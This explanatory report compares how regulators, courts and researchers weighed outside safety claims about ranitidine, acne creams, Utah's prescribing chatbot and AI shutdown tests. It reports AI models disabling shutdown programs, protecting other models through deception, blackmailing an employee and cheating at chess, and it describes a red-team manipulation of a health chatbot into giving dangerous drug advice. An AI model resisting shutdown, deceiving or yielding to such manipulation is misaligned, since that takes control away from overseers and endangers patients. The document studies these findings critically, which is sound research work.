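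The warning's usefulness depends on how dangerous the tablets were, and they seem not to have been very dangerous. The FDA estimates that taking 96 ng of NDMA every day for 70 years adds 1 in 100,000 to a person's risk of cancer. If risk rises in proportion to dose, taking the worst sample in the FDA's table daily for life would add about 9 in 100,000. The agency also compared the levels it found with those in grilled or smoked meat. Several teams have since studied people who took ranitidine, and none has concluded that it causes cancer.

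The FDA had little reason to accept even a small avoidable risk, though one could reasonably say it overreacted. Patients could switch to similar drugs, such as famotidine, in which FDA chemists had found no NDMA. The fault had also gone unnoticed for more than 35 years in one of the most commonly prescribed drugs in the country, because neither the manufacturers nor the regulator had been looking for it until an outsider sent in an exaggerated result.

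The petition deserved enough weight to justify a few weeks of testing in an FDA laboratory, but very little more until the results came back. Its main number was so inaccurate that an official who judged the petition on that alone would have dismissed it. Accepting the number would have meant telling millions of people that they had been swallowing a carcinogen at about 31,000 times the permitted dose.

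### Benzoyl peroxide

Valisure later raised a similar alarm about acne treatments containing benzoyl peroxide, which can break down into benzene, a carcinogen. The dermatologist Christopher Bunick told Dermatology Times (2025) that recent research had found benzene above the FDA's conditional limit of 2 parts per million in many of these products. He cautioned that the research did not show that the products had caused cancer.

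This time Valisure's scientists also published in journals. MedShadow's *Is Benzoyl Peroxide Still Safe* dates the first study to March 2024, and Worst Pills, Best Pills cites a later paper in the *Journal of Investigative Dermatology*. The FDA did not consider the matter settled by peer review and bought the products for testing.

The FDA (2025) announced in March that it had tested 95 of them and found elevated benzene in six. More than 90% had undetectable or extremely low levels. The 95 included every product flagged by outside laboratories that the agency could buy, so the share with elevated benzene in the whole market is probably lower. Companies recalled certain lots of the six, and the maker of a seventh product recalled it after running its own tests. Shops had to remove the recalled products from their shelves, but the FDA did not ask customers to return them, because it considered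 the cancer risk very low even after decades of daily use.

In the same announcement, the FDA complained that outside laboratories were using unvalidated methods, meaning methods not shown to measure what they are supposed to, and said these can report much more benzene than a product contains. This is a plausible explanation for the gap, but it is less specific than the one the agency gave for ranitidine, where it could point to the heating. Some of the gap may also come from age and storage. A tube that passes when an inspector buys it might fail after a summer in a hot car, and changes during storage eventually led to ranitidine's withdrawal. The FDA said it would publish its full results and methods in peer-reviewed journals within months, which would let others judge them. As with ranitidine, it had acted before any journal reviewed its data.

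Valisure had again found a real problem and apparently overstated how common it was. But an official could not have decided what to do about acne cream from Valisure's record on ranitidine. The official might have pulled 95 products from sale if they remembered only the withdrawal, or left the six contaminated ones on the shelves if they remembered only the 3 million figure.

### Who stood to gain

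Valisure seems to have found the ranitidine problem in the ordinary course of business, at its own expense, but it had reasons to prefer an alarming result. Its pharmacy attracts customers by promising drugs it has tested, and in the petition it asked the FDA to require independent chemical testing of medicines, which would create work for laboratories like its own. However, it also stopped selling ranitidine and did not expect a refund for its stock.

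Valisure also had some connection to lawyers. It disclosed in a footnote that the law firm Frank LLP had given it documents about ranitidine's original approval. According to the District Court, plaintiffs filed the first lawsuits over ranitidine at the same time as Valisure filed its petition. The timing suggests that some lawyers knew about the petition in advance, but it does not show that they paid for the tests or influenced them. In the benzoyl peroxide case, a law firm filed its own citizen petition in August 2024.

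Few outside rules governed how Valisure worked. The company says FDA inspectors visited in August 2018 and decided that it did not need to register with the agency, because it did no testing for drug manufacturers. It followed a general international standard for laboratories instead of the stricter practices that apply to drug makers. Valisure was accredited under that standard but still used a method that was unsuitable for ranitidine.

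Emery provides the clearest sign that money may have influenced results. Lawyers for people suing the drugmakers hired its founder, Ramin Najafi, as an expert witness in January 2020, the month he filed his petition. Before they hired him, he had found roughly as much NDMA as the FDA did. The District Court noted that his readings afterwards rose more than tenfold, to an average of about 1,000 ng per tablet. He was by then running many more kinds of test, some with added heat and humidity, so the lawyers' interests may not explain the whole increase.

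The drugmakers, who had the opposite incentive, had also tested ranitidine. They found between 0 and 435 ng per 150 mg tablet, close to the FDA's range. Because the drugmakers wanted a low number and the FDA had no obvious stake, their rough agreement is better evidence than either set of results alone.

### The lawsuits

Tens of thousands of people sued the companies that sold ranitidine, claiming it had given them cancer. The courts had to decide whether a jury should hear the plaintiffs' scientific experts.

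US federal courts apply a test named after a 1993 Supreme Court case, *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*, and Delaware's courts have adopted it. As Justice LeGrow (2025), in *In re Zantac*, sets out for the Delaware Supreme Court, experts may testify only if they rely on sufficient facts, use reliable methods, and apply those methods reliably to the case. The side that calls an expert must show that all of this is more likely true than not. In judging reliability, a court may consider:

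- whether the expert's theory or method can be tested, and whether anyone has tested it;
- whether it has been through peer review and publication;
- its known or potential error rate;
- whether other scientists widely accept it.

The list is not exhaustive, and judges may apply it flexibly. Peer review therefore counts in an expert's favour, but a court can admit unreviewed work or exclude an expert who cites published papers.

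Judge Robin Rosenberg, who handled the federal cases in Florida, excluded all of the plaintiffs' experts in December 2022 and ruled for the drugmakers without a trial. The plaintiffs had already dropped Valisure's figures and relied on Najafi's. Rosenberg considered, among other things, how Najafi's laboratory had validated and documented its methods and their lack of peer review, and found them unreliable. Other experts had estimated the danger of ranitidine from studies of people who ate processed meat or breathed the fumes in rubber factories. Both groups had been exposed to many carcinogens besides NDMA.

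In Delaware, where nearly 75,000 people had sued, a Superior Court trial judge was more permissive. In May 2024 she allowed a new group of experts to testify, reasoning that jurors could weigh the flaws in their work. The state's Supreme Court reversed her in July 2025. It held that judges must not start by presuming that experts should be admitted, and that an expert could use studies of NDMA only after showing that the people in them had received doses comparable to those from ranitidine. The Superior Court then ruled for the drugmakers in its *Opinion and Order on Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026). Mealey's *Judge* (2026) reports that the exclusion of the experts applies to all 80,000 cases consolidated there. The federal plaintiffs have appealed. Minsky's *Zantac MDL Suits Were Improperly Tossed, 11th Circ. Told* (2025) reports that their lawyers argued in October 2025 that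 Rosenberg had wrongly sided with the drugmakers' experts.

Rosenberg acknowledged that her ruling might look surprising, given that the FDA had asked for the drug's withdrawal, but the agency and the courts were answering different questions. The FDA asked whether manufacturers could keep NDMA below a deliberately cautious limit, and a few dozen samples were enough to show that they could not. The plaintiffs had to show that ranitidine can cause particular cancers, which is much harder.

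The courts' approach would also be a poor model for a regulator sorting incoming reports. A judge must admit or exclude an expert, and cannot send chemists to find out who is right. Valisure's petition would probably have failed the *Daubert* test, and the FDA would then have had no reason to run the tests that revealed the real problem.

### How the FDA worked through the finding

The FDA received the claim about ranitidine, examined the method behind it, retested the drug with a method suited to it, and acted on its own result. Times in the table are measured from 13 September 2019, when the petition arrived.

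| Step | What the FDA did in public | Time since the petition arrived |
|---|---|---|
| Receive | Announced that some ranitidine contained NDMA | Same day |
| Examine the method | Explained that heating the sample creates NDMA | 19 days |
| Retest | Published its own readings | 7 weeks |
| Act on its own result | Asked for recalls of products above the limit | 7 weeks |
| | Asked manufacturers to test every lot before release | 12 weeks |
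| | Asked for the withdrawal of all ranitidine | 29 weeks |

In practice the steps overlapped. The agency was already testing ranitidine when it criticised Valisure's method, and it issued its first, mild warning before it had finished either task. Its requests became more drastic as its evidence improved. The last came three months after Emery's petition and relied on stability tests that the FDA had not run in the autumn.

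The agency was also unusually well prepared. It had been investigating NDMA in blood pressure drugs since 2018, so it already had a safety limit, trained chemists and suitable instruments. The FDA took much longer with benzoyl peroxide, making its announcement about a year after the first published study. A regulator that had to develop a safety limit before it could start testing might well need more than a year.

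Patients kept taking ranitidine for more than six months while this happened. At the levels the FDA measured, the delay probably did little harm. If Valisure's figure had been correct, even a seven-week delay would have been hard to defend, so it mattered that the agency examined the method early. It found the heating problem in less than three weeks, and officials then knew they had time to do the rest of the work properly.

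The FDA could also buy the tablets in a pharmacy and test them without Valisure's help or the manufacturers' permission. Officials checking a claim about a medical chatbot may not be able to do the same if the company has since changed the chatbot. The FDA then posted its testing methods so that companies could repeat the work, and the manufacturers reported NDMA levels similar to those the agency had found.

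## A security firm's test of Utah's prescribing chatbot

In January 2026 Utah became the first US state to let an AI system handle routine prescription renewals. The system comes from Doctronic, a New York company that also offers a free health chatbot to the public. That same month the security firm Mindgard got the public chatbot to recommend dangerous drugs and doses. Mindgard had not tested the version that handles renewals in Utah, so officials had to judge how much the public chatbot's fault mattered for the safety of the Utah version.

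### The pilot

Normally, only licensed professionals may renew a prescription in Utah. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which legislators created in 2024, can waive such rules for a limited time so that a company can test a product under supervision. Doctronic signed a waiver with the office and the state's licensing division in October 2025. The office later published it as *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). The waiver lasts 12 months, can be extended once, and requires Doctronic to send monthly reports. The office can end it at any time and for any reason.

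Patients first prove their identity with a selfie and photo ID, according to Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026). The system looks up their existing prescriptions in a national pharmacy database, and the chatbot asks about symptoms, other drugs and changes in their medical history. If it finds no problem, it can renew the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. Otherwise it passes the patient to a doctor. It may not start a new drug or change a treatment, and it handles only about 190 common medicines, excluding injections and controlled substances such as opioids. Michelle Mello, a health law scholar quoted in Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, considers most of the 190 low risk.

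Doctors are meant to check less as the pilot goes on. In Phase One, they review every renewal before it reaches a pharmacy. In Phase Two, they review every renewal soon afterwards, and in Phase Three they review only a random sample. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Nolan (2026, *As Utah gives AI the power to prescribe some drugs*) that doctors would check the first 250 renewals in each drug category and later a 10% sample. Healthesystems, a pharmacy benefits company, instead describes Phase One as the first 250 patients and Phase Two as the next 1,000.

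### What Mindgard reported

Mindgard is a London firm that grew out of Lancaster University and sells tools for finding weaknesses in AI systems. It gave its report first to Axios, which covered it in *Researchers trick a bot that prescribes meds*. Mindgard says it manipulated the chatbot into stating that the standard dose of the opioid OxyContin was 30 mg every 12 hours, triple the usual dose for most adults. The chatbot also recommended methamphetamine as a treatment and falsely said COVID-19 vaccines had been suspended. Aaron Portnoy, Mindgard's chief product officer, said such systems were among the easiest things he had ever broken.

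Mindgard says it contacted Doctronic's support team on 23 January and received an automated message two days later marking the issue as resolved. On 27 January Mindgard told the company that the flaws remained and that it planned to go public. Doctronic's support system closed that ticket too. Mindgard published on 4 March, 40 days after its first message. Doctronic told Axios that it takes security research seriously and welcomes responsible disclosure. But if Mindgard's account is accurate, the company had no reliable way to get a safety report to someone who would read it.

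### A faulty component and a harmful system

Doctronic did not deny that its chatbot had produced the statements. Matt Pavelle, its other co-founder, argued in MedCity News' *The Saga of Utah's Rx Refill Bot* that unsafe text "doesn't authorize a prescription". He said the Utah version takes medicines from the patient's records, checks doses against outside databases and can renew only existing prescriptions, so even if a researcher got the chatbot to offer a larger dose, the rest of the software would not supply it. Peter Garraghan, Mindgard's founder, replied that his firm could neither prove nor disprove that a separate Utah version existed.

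Mindgard found a component fault, meaning one part of a product did something it should not. System harm happens only when a fault gets past the rest of the product and injures someone. In Utah, a request for extra OxyContin would have to get past the drug list, the pharmacy record, the dose check, a doctor and a pharmacist. Doctronic clearly has the stronger argument on that example.

A drug on the list is a harder case. Alan Smith, the family doctor who chairs Utah's Medical Licensing Board, points out in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026) that the list includes blood thinners, which become dangerous if the patient develops a stomach ulcer. The prescription would be valid and the dose correct, so the software would have to learn about the ulcer from the conversation. A manipulated chatbot might approve the renewal anyway. But a patient determined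 to get the drug could deny having an ulcer, which takes no technical skill and might also fool a human doctor.

Mindgard also warned that a user could distort the medical summaries the chatbot writes. A doctor who relied on such a summary would be checking the chatbot's decision against the chatbot's own account of the patient. Pavelle answered that Doctronic never supplies controlled substances, whatever appears in a note. That answer covers OxyContin but not blood thinners, which aren't controlled substances.

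| Safeguard | What it should stop | What might still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Drug list and pharmacy record | New drugs and controlled substances | A listed drug that has become unsafe for this patient |
| Dose and interaction checks | Wrong doses and dangerous combinations | An interaction with a medicine the patient does not mention |
| Doctor's review before dispensing | Renewals a clinician would refuse | A renewal that looks safe in a misleading summary |
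| Pharmacist | Errors visible at the counter | A problem that shows only in laboratory results |

A system can also cause harm when all its components work correctly. The AI policy office concedes in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026) that a pharmacy record shows which drugs a patient has received but not, for example, whether the patient's kidneys are failing. The chatbot could ask every question correctly and still renew a drug the patient should stop taking, and making it more resistant to manipulation would not prevent that error.

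Testing the whole renewal service would have settled most of the dispute. Doctronic could have given outside testers a copy of the Utah version with invented patients and a dummy pharmacy. The agreement already required the company to keep testing systems separate from live ones, so this should not have been very difficult. The testers would have tried to obtain unlisted drugs, larger doses, and renewals for patients whose invented histories made the drug unsafe. Doctors would have reviewed the requests without knowing which were tests.

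The main result is how many improper renewals reach the dummy pharmacy, with and without the doctors' review. The figure without review matters because most renewals in Phase Three would go out without it. If 300 attempts all failed, the true success rate for attempts of that kind would probably be below 1% (roughly 3 divided by 300), although a cleverer attacker might try something else.

Mindgard could not properly have run this test alone. It would have had to pose as Utah patients on the live service, perhaps obtaining real drugs, with uncertain legal protection. Utah could have ordered the test, because the agreement lets the AI policy office require further safeguards.

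### How Utah responded

The AI policy office posted its assessment about three months into the pilot, on a page titled *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. The office acknowledged that a red-teaming report had found "potential vulnerabilities under adversarial usage". But it concluded that the pilot's safeguards made harm to typical users much less likely, and that hard stops prevented unauthorised dispensing of controlled substances.

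This is probably right, but typical users do not try to manipulate chatbots, and the office published no test of the Utah version to support its view. The office also said nobody had reported a serious safety incident. That is only mildly reassuring, because doctors were approving every renewal at the time and would have stopped many of the AI's mistakes.

In a letter dated 20 April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) recommended that the state suspend the pilot immediately. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed the letter, which did not mention Mindgard. They argued that every refill requires a fresh clinical judgement about side effects, interactions and whether the drug still works. They also objected that the state had not consulted the board, which learned of the agreement only after the system was live. Neither objection depends on whether the chatbot can be manipulated.

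The state refused the next day. In *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), the heads of the licensing division and the AI policy office said the pilot was already safe because a doctor reviewed every renewal. They added that several medical professionals had examined the plan before launch, and that the board's role was advisory.

The officials' answer is sound for Phase One but does little to justify Phase Three. MedCity News notes that even in Phase One, the reviewing doctors are Doctronic's employees. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group that backed the board in May, warned that such review can become rubber-stamping.

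The Utah Medical Board ratified its letter unanimously on 21 May, according to its *Meeting Minutes* (2026). Members again objected to how the state had launched the pilot, and Smith worried about patients who leave things out of their medical history. Neither these minutes nor those of the board's June meeting with outside experts mention Mindgard. Some members may have read about its report in the news, but the board evidently did not rely on it.

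The clinical objections did change the pilot. In its memorandum of 6 May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, from the list. For three drugs that prevent blood clots, it wanted screening questions about bleeding before each renewal, a doctor's visit after about 90 days, and current laboratory results on file. It also wanted Doctronic to encourage patients to share their health records and to delete a clause denying liability for malpractice. The office attributed the concerns about particular drugs to members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards.

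The office stopped short of requiring health records. It argued that Utah pharmacists can already give emergency refills without them, and that the list excluded drugs needing routine laboratory monitoring. The second argument seems to conflict with the office's own proposal to require laboratory results for several drugs on the list.

The office later reported, in board slides titled *Healthcare AI*, that doctors agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with one another. It had also started an independent evaluation and arranged for a third party to validate the reported data. These are useful steps, but the slides do not mention any attempt to manipulate the system.

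The pilot was still in Phase One in July, when The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that Doctronic expected to move soon to fully automated refills. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reports that by October Utah also had pilots with Legion, Nolla and August AI, and that two health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, had signed on. The Utah Department of Commerce requires Legion's AI, which renews some psychiatric drugs, to agree with doctors on more than 98% of the first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000. A system could meet both targets and still be easy to manipulate, since few ordinary patients will try to manipulate it.

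### Two companies with something to sell

Mindgard had a commercial reason to publish an alarming result. It also chose examples that were shocking but less relevant to the pilot, since the Utah version handles neither OxyContin nor methamphetamine. But Doctronic accepted Mindgard's basic claim that a user could talk the public chatbot into giving dangerous advice, so believing that claim does not require trusting Mindgard. Both companies say the weakness is common to large language models.

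Doctronic had at least as much reason to publish a favourable result. When it applied for the waiver, it cited a study of 500 urgent-care telehealth visits in which the AI's leading diagnosis matched the doctor's in 81% of cases and its treatment plan in 99.2%. Pavelle and Oskowitz are among the authors, and the paper had no independent review. The much higher match rate for treatment suggests that the authors counted matches generously, though different illnesses sometimes call for the same treatment.

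A bigger problem is that the study did not cover renewals. Deciding how to treat a new complaint is a different task from deciding whether someone should stay on a drug after two years. Yet a state spokesperson, Melanie Hall, citing Doctronic's data, told Axios that the AI's "prescription recommendations" had matched those of doctors in more than 99% of cases.

Mindgard and Doctronic had both tested something other than Utah's renewal service. Officials emphasised this about Mindgard's report, but Hall passed on Doctronic's figure as if it applied to prescribing in general. Mindgard's test strongly supports its narrow claim about the public chatbot, but the 500 cases are weak evidence that the AI can renew prescriptions safely. Eric Bressman, a professor of medicine at the University of Pennsylvania, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that Utah should have demanded data on refills before the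 launch.

The state can reasonably reply that the pilot exists to collect such data, and that delay can harm patients. Doctronic's founders, quoted in Fierce Healthcare's *Utah Medical Licensing Board urges state to shut down Doctronic AI*, blame 125,000 US deaths a year on patients not taking their medication. That estimate includes people who cannot afford their drugs, and faster renewals would not help them, but some patients probably do miss doses while waiting for an appointment. Mindgard's report was a good enough reason to test the Utah version before Phase Two, but not to suspend the pilot while doctors were checking every renewal.

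### The FDA's position

The FDA retested ranitidine itself, but it has largely not intervened in the Utah pilot. A spokesperson said in July that the agency had not authorised any AI chatbots and was committed to encouraging medical innovation while keeping safety central. Doctronic's executives would not say whether they had sought the FDA's permission.

It is unclear whether the chatbot falls under FDA regulation. States regulate the practice of medicine, while the FDA regulates medical devices, which can include software. Utah and Doctronic maintain that renewing prescriptions is medical practice, according to Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania. Penn LDI adds that a bill in Congress would let AI systems prescribe with state approval, which suggests that present law is at best unsettled. According to a New England Journal of Medicine article cited by Public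 Citizen, the chatbot "should probably be considered a device", but nothing will happen unless the FDA takes action against Doctronic.

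## Tests of whether AI models resist being shut down

In 2025 Palisade Research, a non-profit, claimed that some AI models interfere when someone tries to switch them off. Mindgard and Doctronic could not settle their argument because outsiders could not test the Utah service, but Palisade published its code and the transcripts of its runs, so other researchers could repeat the test and alter it. They soon confirmed the behaviour, and most of the argument since then has been about its cause.

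### The experiment

Palisade gave each model a few simple maths problems to solve on an isolated computer. The model used a command to fetch each problem. Partway through, a message warned that the computer would shut down the next time the model used the command. The model could use it anyway and leave the task unfinished, or first disable the short program that carried out the shutdown. Palisade counted a run as resistance only if the model succeeded in disabling this program.

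When Palisade gave no instruction about shutdowns, OpenAI's o3 disabled the shutdown program in 79 of 100 runs. After Palisade added the sentence "allow yourself to be shut down", o3 still tried to avoid the shutdown in 7 of 100 runs, according to Windows Report's *OpenAI's o3 model refused shutdown requests in test, raising real concerns*. The news site DIGIT reports that two other OpenAI models also did this, codex-mini in 12 of 100 runs and o4-mini at least once. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet always complied when given the instruction, and Claude 4 Opus complied even without it.

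Palisade suspected that training caused the behaviour. Developers reward the newest models for solving maths and coding problems, and may accidentally reward them more for getting round obstacles than for following instructions exactly.

When Palisade announced these results on X in May 2025, some readers objected that the models had conflicting orders, because they could not both finish the problems and let the computer shut down. Palisade therefore tried clearer instructions, and in July it published a longer account online, covering more than a hundred experiments.

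One of the new wordings told the model to allow the shutdown "even if you have not completed the task", but codex-mini still disabled the program in 47% of runs, up from 12% in May, when the instruction was less clear. The increase seems to be mainly because Palisade also moved the instruction from the user's message to the system prompt, which contains a developer's standing instructions for an application. OpenAI trains its models to put the developer's instructions above the user's, so the move should have made the model more obedient, and Palisade could not explain why it had the opposite effect. An even stronger wording, which put the shutdown above all other instructions, reduced the interference but did not end it.

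A single rate from this experiment therefore means little without the exact wording of the instruction and where it appeared. Someone who read only that o3 resisted shutdown 79% of the time, or only that it did so 7% of the time, would have a poor idea of how o3 behaves.

### Google DeepMind's reanalysis

Researchers at Google DeepMind, which develops Gemini, soon looked for a simpler explanation. They rebuilt the test from Palisade's transcripts and ran it on Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times with each set of instructions. They used a stricter measure than Palisade, counting Gemini as compliant only if it immediately asked for the next problem. Even looking at the shutdown program counted as a failure.

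| What the researchers told Gemini 2.5 Pro | Runs in which it complied at once |
|---|---|
| Nothing in advance about a shutdown | 7% |
| Allow the shutdown | 84% |
| Allow the shutdown, which takes priority over everything else | 100% |
| The same, with a warning that a newer model will replace it | 100% |
| Shut down only after submitting the answers | 100% |

The researchers also read the reasoning that Gemini wrote before it acted. When it failed to comply, it wrote that it needed to complete the maths task or at least save its progress. In 89% of the runs in which it failed to comply despite the basic instruction, it also considered whether the shutdown message was part of the real challenge, so it was apparently often trying to work out what the testers wanted.

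OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also stopped resisting shutdown when the instructions stated priorities explicitly, with no resistance in 500 runs each. Their true failure rates under that wording are therefore probably below about 0.6%, and Gemini's is probably below 0.3%.

In the most informative test, shown in the last row of the table, the researchers restored the original instructions but sent the shutdown order only after the model had submitted its answers. A goal of staying on would still have given the model a reason to resist, but a goal of finishing the task would not. All three models complied every time.

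The researchers concluded that ambiguous instructions explained the behaviour better than a survival drive did. They did not claim that their wording would work in other settings, and they still saw a real risk of accidents, because developers cannot foresee every conflict between instructions. For example, they had to tell Gemini which command to run, because it sometimes took "allow the shutdown" to mean that it should do nothing. In their version of the test, Palisade's clearer wordings worked less well than the researchers' own.

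Google has an interest in a harmless explanation for its model's behavior. But the researchers also tested a competitor's models and published their instructions, so anyone who doubted the result could repeat the test.

### Palisade's reply and a one-week replication

Palisade's researchers accepted most of this. They replied that they had never attributed the behaviour to a general wish to survive, and agreed that the models were mainly trying to finish their task. But they had found that the instruction giving shutdown priority did not stop every model they tested from resisting shutdown.

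They also questioned how much anyone can learn from a prompt that makes a behaviour disappear, because there are so many possible prompts that a patient researcher can find one to remove almost any behaviour, and probably one to produce it. Palisade conceded that a startling result also means less if the team tried hundreds of setups to get it. It said it had found shutdown resistance on about the second attempt, but acknowledged that outsiders could not know this. Registering the plan in advance, as most clinical trials do, would have helped outsiders assess that claim.

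In December 2025 a participant in a course project run by BlueDot, which teaches AI safety, spent a week repeating the experiment on o4-mini alone, using Palisade's code. When the system prompt included the instruction to allow shutdown, the model disabled the program in about 15 of 100 runs, compared with 23.4% of 1,000 runs in Palisade's test. Chance alone would produce a gap that large roughly one time in twenty, so the results are just about compatible. With wording based on Google DeepMind's, the participant saw no resistance in another 100 runs.

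This was a small project by someone learning the methods, but it is useful evidence because it shows that an outsider could get Palisade's code to work and observe both the resistance to shutdown and its disappearance. It used the same test design, so it could not reveal a flaw in that design. The participant cautioned that resistance might return under more pressure or with a different shutdown mechanism.

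### The journal version

*Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026), published in the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, reports more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models. Several models, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes disabled a shutdown mechanism to finish a simple task. Some did so in up to 97% of runs (95% confidence interval 96% to 98%) even when explicitly instructed not to interfere with the mechanism.

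The 97% is the highest rate under such an instruction, not a typical one. The interval is narrow because the team ran that combination of model and wording many times, and it applies only to that combination. The figure doesn't contradict Google DeepMind's zeros, because those came from three models and a wording that spelled out the priorities. Together, the two results suggest that an explicit instruction can be anywhere from almost completely ineffective to almost perfectly effective, depending on the case.

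The journal article is broader than the July web post and covers more models. Its title limits the claim to "some" models and names unfinished tasks as the cause, which is close to what Palisade and Google DeepMind had already agreed on. Peer review does not account for all of the expansion. Palisade had released a version of the paper in September 2025, and by December the course participant could compare results with a condition that Palisade had run 1,000 times. It is unclear which of the other changes the reviewers requested, but the central finding did not change during review.

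An official who waited for the journal version would have gained larger samples and some assurance that specialists had read the paper. But the most important correction to the early headlines came from rival researchers, who published it online within months of the first announcement.

### What the evidence settles

There is no longer serious doubt that AI models sometimes resist being shut down in tests. Palisade released its transcripts, Google DeepMind reproduced the behaviour in its own version of the test, and a course participant saw it on a first attempt. Peer review adds a little to this evidence, which was already strong.

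How far the behaviour generalises is much less certain. It appears in models from several companies, but some models never showed it. Palisade Research reported in February 2026 that a language model controlling a robot had also resisted shutdown, and that explicit instructions reduced but did not eliminate this in simulated trials. Fortune (2026) describes a working paper by researchers at two University of California campuses, who gave seven models a task that would lead to another AI model's shutdown. All seven took steps to protect the other model, and some of those steps involved deception. A tendency to complete tasks can't easily explain this, because completing the task would have caused the shutdown. The models may have been protecting each other, or playing a part suggested by the scenario.

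These tests are all staged, so they are poor evidence of how often a model would interfere in ordinary use. Palisade also left the shutdown program where the models could edit it, which a careful operator would not do. OpenAI and Google have released newer models since Palisade ran its tests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which more than a hundred experts helped write, finds too little evidence to tell whether such tendencies in today's models would lead to a loss of control.

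The evidence does not show a drive for self-preservation. If anything, it suggests there isn't one, since models complied once they had finished the maths, and the threat of replacement made no difference when the priorities were clear. One of Palisade's experiments fits the survival explanation better, because all the models resisted more when warned that they would "never run again" after the shutdown. But Palisade called this prompt unrealistic and thought the models had probably recognised it as fiction. They could have been imitating the many stories in their training data about machines that resist being shut down.

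The models' explanations are not much help. When Palisade asked why they had disabled the program, they often answered that they needed to complete the task. One claimed it had been instructed to override the shutdown, though it had been instructed to allow it.

Some safety researchers think it hardly matters whether a model cares about its own survival. They have long argued that almost any goal gives a capable system a reason to avoid being switched off, because it cannot achieve the goal once it is off. On this view, a model that disables a shutdown program to finish a set of maths problems is an early, harmless example of what they predicted. Others reply that a goal from the user's instructions is much less dangerous than one the model carries from task to task, because the user can also tell the model that shutdown takes priority. The danger therefore depends largely on whether plain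 instructions will keep working as models become more capable and meet situations their instructions don't cover, which Palisade's tests with maths problems cannot show.

### Lessons from a Chimp

The difference between what a model does and why it does it also matters in wider research on "scheming", meaning that an AI system covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. In July 2025, twelve researchers at the UK AI Security Institute criticised this field in *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025), comparing it to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language.

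Ape language projects began with exciting anecdotes. A chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water bird" when she saw a swan, and her trainers thought she had invented the phrase. Then the psychologist Herbert Terrace recorded and counted everything his own chimpanzee, Nim, signed. He found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the right signs, and that Nim's longest "sentence" was a 16-sign string of repeated demands for an orange. Funding for the field collapsed after he published.

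Summerfield and colleagues see similar faults in research on scheming: reliance on anecdotes, missing control conditions, vague theories and language that credits models with human motives. As far as they could tell, none of the main studies of scheming they cite had yet been peer reviewed. One of their examples is a widely quoted story from 2023, in which GPT-4 supposedly hired a worker through the website TaskRabbit and lied to him about being blind. Retellings usually omit that a researcher had suggested using the site and had browsed the web on the model's behalf.

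Some critics of shutdown tests argue that a frightening scenario can make an ordinary result look alarming. If researchers told a model to recommend one dessert but also told it that another was better, nobody would worry if it wavered between them. The critics think a model that wavers between answering questions and shutting down is doing much the same thing. Google DeepMind's reanalysis largely supports this view for Gemini. The comparison works less well for Palisade's later experiments, in which some models disabled the shutdown program even though the instructions said which order took priority.

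They also criticise another Palisade study, in which models cheated at chess. They accept its main claim about o3, which tried to rewrite the board in 74% of games. But Palisade's definition of a hack also covered unexpected moves, and a model that makes an odd move may just be bad at chess.

The critics expect safety researchers to reply that a single example is enough if the worst case is catastrophic. The critics answer that one example may be a fluke, just as a tennis player who wrongly calls one ball out may have made an honest mistake, and that only repetition can show a pattern. They also expect the argument that officials should accept weaker evidence because the stakes are so high, and respond that this invites groupthink and that bad studies damage the whole field's credibility. This response partly confuses believing a claim with acting on it. High stakes should not make anyone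 more confident that a claim is true, but they can justify acting on a claim that is only fairly likely.

They concede more to the objection that AI models, unlike chimpanzees, improve every few months. They accept that this pace sometimes justifies publishing a hasty report, but they think the field has gone too far towards speed. Their own paper also appeared as a preprint.

Palisade later answered part of the criticism by running more than 100,000 trials, reporting confidence intervals, and varying one instruction at a time, which is a reasonable form of control. Google DeepMind added the missing control by removing the conflict between instructions. Both sets of experiments came after Palisade's first announcement had made headlines.

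### What officials took from it

The clearest official record of Palisade's experiment is an entry in an AI incident database run by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. OECD's *OpenAI o3 Model Defies Shutdown Commands and Exposes Linux Kernel Vulnerability* (2025) classifies the May result as a hazard, because similar behaviour could plausibly cause harm in real use. The entry describes what o3 did and calls it a malfunction, without attributing it to a wish to survive. But an AI system wrote the text, and the OECD warns readers not to treat it as its official view.

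British legislators have relied more on a different experiment, in which Anthropic placed models in a fictional company and some of them blackmailed an employee. The House of Lords Library cited the preprint on this experiment in its briefing for a debate on 8 January 2026. The briefing also stated that experts agree current systems cannot undermine human control. Nobody in the debate mentioned Palisade (Hansard, 2026), but Lord Goldsmith described the blackmail test as a glimpse of losing control. Lord Clement-Jones said the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio had reported that systems in experiments had "chosen their own preservation over human safety".

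Three weeks later the Bishop of Hereford told the Lords that early experimental systems had "prioritised their own survival", even threatening blackmail (Hansard, 2026). He supported an international moratorium on superintelligence. Goldsmith had mostly described a behaviour, whereas the bishop and Clement-Jones stated a motive as though the experiments had established it. Summerfield and colleagues had warned against inferring motives in this way six months earlier, and pointed out that the designers of the blackmail test had closed off other ways for the model to reach its goal.

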